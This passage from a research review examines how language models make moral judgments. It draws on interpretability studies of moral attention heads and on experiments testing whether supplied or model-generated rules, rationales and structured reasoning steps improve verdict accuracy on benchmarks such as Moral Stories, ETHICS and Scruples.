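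### Evidence from inside the model

These studies all use the model's output to infer what produced its verdict. Researchers can also alter the model's computation directly. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as comforting and mocking a crying child. They had 14 models, with up to 14 billion weights each, continue the phrases.

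They studied attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they selected the ten heads that mattered most for moral judgments. Removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in an existing ethics benchmark by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

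The same heads were about as important for judgments about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. When the prompt contained the word "morally", their share of the total effect was the same on moral pairs as on these other pairs (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. These models seem to use largely the same mechanisms for moral and non-moral judgments.

Yet the models could tell the two apart, since when asked what a phrase was a matter of, they preferred the annotators' answer over four others 81 to 92 percent of the time. To test whether this knowledge affected the verdict, Liga and colleagues altered the part of the internal state associated with moral words in eight of the models. This weakened the preference for the morally better version in seven of them, but only by 2 to 11 percent.

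So a model can correctly identify which kind of norm applies while its verdict barely depends on that information. A generator that labels its rule "morality" or "social norm", as Social Chemistry's does, could label a case correctly and still reveal little about how a model judged it. The rule itself may reveal more than the label, because the important heads responded to the words that differed within a pair. A rule against mocking children, for example, could mention what influenced the verdict. The study didn't test this, since it didn't ask the models for rules.

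*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives moral categories a larger role. For each foundation, the researchers averaged a model's internal states over scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. Adding the resulting direction to the model's internal state shifted its moral answers in predictable ways. This shows that the direction can influence an answer when researchers add it, but not that the model normally relies on it. Liga and colleagues instead removed information, which gives better evidence of what a verdict depends on.

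Researchers could also use removal to run the roommate-permission test inside the model. After the model gives a verdict and a rule about consent, they could weaken its internal representation of consent and measure how far the verdict moves. Unlike an edit to the text, this would also affect information that the model inferred but the case doesn't state. Researchers would need to isolate the representation of consent from those of neighboring ideas such as harm, which is difficult. Liga and colleagues found that most of the supposedly moral features they had located responded mainly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt.

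## Does stating a rule first make moral judgments more accurate?

Stating a rule before a verdict can change the verdict, but it improves accuracy only if more verdicts are then correct. In the studies below, a verdict is correct if it matches a label people gave the case.

To judge a case by a rule, a model has to find a rule that fits and then apply it. An experiment in which people supply the rule tests only whether the model can apply it. When the model writes the rule itself, it also has to find a good one, and a bad rule can lead to a wrong verdict.

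### Rules that people supply

Emelin and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify actions from Moral Stories as normative or divergent. They gave the classifier one action at a time, along with increasing amounts of the story.

| Input | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Action alone | 0.84 |
| Action and norm | 0.92 |
| Action, norm and context | 0.93 |
| Action, norm, context and consequence | 0.99 |

Adding the worker's norm halved the error rate, from 16 to 8 percent. Each norm appears with two actions, one for each label, so the classifier couldn't infer the label from the norm alone and had to relate the action to the norm.

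Even so, the result overstates how much a rule helps with moral judgment, because in this corpus the norm defines the label. In the story about driving to work in a large SUV, a classifier given only the action has no way to detect that the story is about carbon emissions. If the norm had been about getting to work on time, the same drive could have been the normative action. Part of the eight-point gain therefore comes from giving the classifier the standard used to label the action, and real cases don't come with such a standard.

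Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, found a larger gain on a task that involves norms but no moral verdict. A speaker makes an ambiguous request, and the model has to pick the object the speaker means. For example, someone cooking asks for "the mug" with one clean mug and two dirty ones nearby. The clean mug is the correct choice because the norm is to cook with clean tools.

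Twelve models averaged about 44 percent accuracy when they received a description of the scene and a formal-logic version of it. Adding a list of the norms raised the average to 70.5 percent. GPT-4.1 rose from 59.6 to 99.6 percent, so it could almost always identify which norm on the list applied.

But the researchers generated the test's 9,000 scenes from the same norms, so a model that follows the list correctly is scored as right by definition. Abrams and colleagues showed 120 initial scenes to people who hadn't seen the list, and kept the 51 in which the object favored by the norm got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, only 31 to 65 percent of responses, depending on the norm, chose that object and no other. GPT-4.1's near-perfect score shows that it can follow stated norms, but not that it understands requests the way people do.

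A weaker form of help is to tell a model that a norm may exist, without saying what the norm is. One prompt in *LoSoNA* did this for group conversations with unstated norms, such as answering yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". This prompt raised the eight models' average accuracy from 33.2 to 46.1 percent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for about four fifths of that gain. The other six models gained 3.5 points on average, and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost 10.5. With the hint, Gemini corrected 18 of its 24 failures and kept all 14 of its successes, so it could usually infer and follow the norm when prompted to look for one. However, the models never had to write the norm down, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as a measure of moral judgment.

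### Rules that the model writes

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, tested whether generated norms make verdicts more accurate. Their system, ClarityEthic, consists of three T5 models:

1. A rationale generator writes one explanation for supporting an action and another for opposing it.
2. A norm generator condenses each rationale into a norm.
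3. A scorer decides whether to support or oppose the action.

For a woman who stays silent about a crime, the system writes "It is bad to be a snitch" in favor of her silence and "It is good to speak up against crimes" against it. Sun and colleagues put the rationale before the norm because norms are short and abstract, while a rationale can explain how a norm applies to a particular action. ChatGPT wrote the rationales used to train the first model.

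In the standard version, the scorer receives only the action. The norms and rationales accompany its verdict as explanations but don't influence it. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues tested giving them to the scorer too. It scored each side with that side's norm or rationale, and the side with the higher score won. The second column of results comes from ETHICS, a benchmark of short cases about justice, duty and virtue.

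| Input to the scorer | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action alone | 0.838 | 0.761 |
| Action and generated norms | 0.827 | 0.659 |
| Action and generated rationales | 0.780 | 0.737 |

Every addition lowered accuracy. With norms, the model judged 22 fewer of the 2,000 Moral Stories actions correctly, which could be chance, and about 250 fewer of the 2,436 ETHICS actions, which is too large a drop to be chance. But the "norms" for ETHICS only describe a moral concept, such as "giving people what they are due", so that result is weak evidence about rules of thumb. The safest conclusion is that generated norms did not help, since the evidence that they did serious harm is weak.

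The rationales lowered performance on Moral Stories by nearly six points. This may be because the generator writes rationales for both sides of every case, including the side that people reject. Sun and colleagues suspect that the scorer overfits to particular wording and does not fully capture the moral context.

Norms and rationales did help during training. A scorer trained on actions alone reached 0.806 on Moral Stories. Adding norms to some of the training inputs raised this to 0.820, adding rationales raised it to 0.825, and adding both raised it to 0.838. All four scorers received only the action at test time. Training on examples with norms can therefore improve a model's judgments, even if stating a norm before each new verdict doesn't help.

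The results were more favorable for prompted models. Sun and colleagues also had ChatGPT and GPT-4o set out a supporting and an opposing side, each with its own norm, and choose the better side. On Moral Stories, this raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 0.725 to 0.781 and GPT-4o's from 0.752 to 0.780. On ETHICS, the gains were about two percentage points for ChatGPT and one for GPT-4o. The comparison doesn't show whether the norms helped or whether considering both sides was enough.

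### How a wrong rule affects the verdict

A generated rule helps in some cases and misleads in others, so its overall effect depends on how often it is right and how much damage it does when it is wrong. Let q be the share of cases in which the rule is right:

accuracy with rules = q × (accuracy with a right rule) + (1 − q) × (accuracy with a wrong rule)

Suppose that the rule is right 75 percent of the time, which is close to the share of relevant norms that T5 wrote for Moral Stories. Emelin and colleagues' classifier can supply the other numbers, 0.84 without a rule and 0.92 with a right one. The extra step then breaks even when

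0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × (accuracy with a wrong rule) = 0.84

Solving this shows that writing a rule first breaks even when accuracy with a wrong rule is 0.60. It helps if that accuracy is higher and hurts if it is lower. The table works out four possibilities, and its last column shows how often the rule would have to be right to break even.

| What a wrong rule does | Accuracy with a wrong rule | Overall accuracy | Right rules needed |
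| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, because the classifier ignores it | 0.84 | 0.900 | any share |
| Misleads the classifier occasionally | 0.70 | 0.865 | 64% |
| Reduces the classifier to guessing | 0.50 | 0.815 | 81% |
| Reverses the verdict | 0.08 | 0.710 | 90% |

If the classifier applied a reversed rule, such as "It is OK to hit a friend", as reliably as a correct one, it would reach the wrong verdict 92 percent of the time (last row).

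Right rules outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so a wrong rule can lower accuracy by up to three times as much as a right rule raises it without reducing overall accuracy. Here a right rule raises accuracy by 8 points, so a wrong one can lower it by up to 24.

A more accurate model has less to gain from stating a rule first. If a model is already right 94 percent of the time and a right rule raises this to 96, stating a rule first will make it less accurate overall if a wrong rule lowers its accuracy by more than 6 points. The same rule generator could therefore improve a weak model's verdicts and make a strong model's worse.

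The calculation also assumes that the cases where the generator writes a right rule are as hard as those where it writes a wrong one. This is probably false, because a case that is hard to judge is often hard to write a rule for. Suppose that the classifier, without any rule, gets 92 percent of verdicts right on cases where the generator would write a right rule and 60 percent on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 84 percent, but a right rule that brings accuracy to 92 percent now adds nothing, because the classifier already reaches 92 percent on those cases without it.

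Sun and colleagues' result for Moral Stories would fit these numbers. If three quarters of their norms were right and worked as well as human ones, an overall accuracy of 0.827 would imply an accuracy of about 0.55 with the rest, only slightly better than guessing. This is only one possible explanation, because nobody has measured what share of their system's norms are right or how accurate its judgments are when the norms are wrong.

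A rule can also be sound and relevant but lead to the wrong verdict. Of the four rules about the chatbot that smokes marijuana, two count for its reply and two against it. A model that wrote one of the four at random and followed it would approve of the reply half the time, whatever most people thought. Raters could reasonably call all four relevant, so 75 percent relevance doesn't mean that 75 percent of the rules lead to the right verdict.

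Developers can try to limit the damage by having the model consider rules on both sides before deciding, as in the prompts for ChatGPT and GPT-4o. They can also tell the model that it may disregard a rule, as Zhang and colleagues do when they warn their answering model that the supplied norms may be incomplete or wrong. If the warning works, it moves the model towards the first row of the table.

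### Steps other than a rule

A model can also reason before its verdict without writing a rule. In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu's group trained small models to work through four steps. For the marijuana reply, the steps might look like this:

1. **Action:** The reply describes smoking marijuana.
2. **Consequence:** Smoking could harm the smoker's health.
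3. **Moral foundation:** The action goes against care.
4. **Sentiment:** The reply is positive about the action.

The verdict would then be "disagree". The last step matters because a reply that mentioned smoking to warn against it should get the opposite verdict.

To create the training examples, the researchers gave a DeepSeek model the correct verdicts and had it explain how the steps led to them. During testing, the small models had to produce both the steps and the verdict themselves. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the verdict alone or on ordinary step-by-step explanations, which DeepSeek also wrote after seeing the correct verdict. The table shows the range of accuracy over three amounts of training data.

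| Model | Verdict only | Ordinary steps | The four steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 0.15–0.50 | 0.63–0.65 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 0.16–0.25 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 0.42–0.49 | 0.63–0.64 | 0.69–0.72 |

The models trained on the verdict alone make a poor baseline because several scored far below one third, the accuracy expected from guessing among the three possible verdicts. This suggests a problem with the form of their answers or with their training. The ordinary explanations are a fairer comparison, and the four steps scored about 6 to 12 points higher than them in every setting.

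This is the best evidence that structured moral reasoning improves verdicts, but it has limits. The researchers report the best of three training runs, and their full-agreement data leave out contested cases, where the choice of rule matters most. They also did not test the steps separately, so one or two of them could account for the whole gain.

In one experiment, they let a model finish its reasoning, replaced the moral foundations it had inferred with the annotators', and then had it give a verdict. Accuracy rose consistently, so some of the model's wrong verdicts had depended on foundations it had inferred incorrectly.

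Correct moral foundations helped models much less when they gave a verdict without any intermediate steps. Supplying the foundations in the input raised accuracy in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five. A correct foundation apparently helps only if the model has learned how to get from it to a verdict, and the same may be true of a correct rule.

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, improved models' moral judgments by changing only the prompts. They tested 12 open models, with 3 to 123 billion weights, on four sets of moral cases. Asking for reasoning before the verdict gave higher average accuracy in every model family than asking for the verdict alone. Prompts with more moral structure raised accuracy further. The largest gains came from prompts that asked the model to reason from first principles and from prompts that combined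 a psychological list of ten basic values with care ethics, a theory that emphasizes empathy and relationships. Small and medium-sized models benefited most.

Of these methods, reasoning from first principles is the closest to stating a rule first, because the model derives its verdict from basic principles and definitions. But in a paragraph of such reasoning, the model can weigh several principles and describe the case in detail, which it can't do in a ten-word rule, so the gains don't show that a single rule would help.

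Stronger models gain less from stating a rule first, at least on easy cases. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. On brief everyday cases from ETHICS, the best prompt for each model reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.96. The prompts to reason from values or from first principles were not among the three best for any model. With plain instructions and no examples, Claude already scored 0.94 and Gemini 0.93.

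The ranking changed on Scruples, a set of longer conflicts from r/AmItheAsshole with five possible verdicts. Plain instructions were not among the top three prompts for any of the four models. Reasoning from first principles was in the top three for Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and reasoning from values was for GPT-4.1 and Claude. The highest score any model reached was only 0.66, by Claude with a prompt that included five worked examples and brief reasoning. Claude scored 0.63 when reasoning from first principles and 0.61 when reasoning from values. The examples came from Scruples, so they may have taught Claude how Reddit users assign blame as well as how to reason about it.
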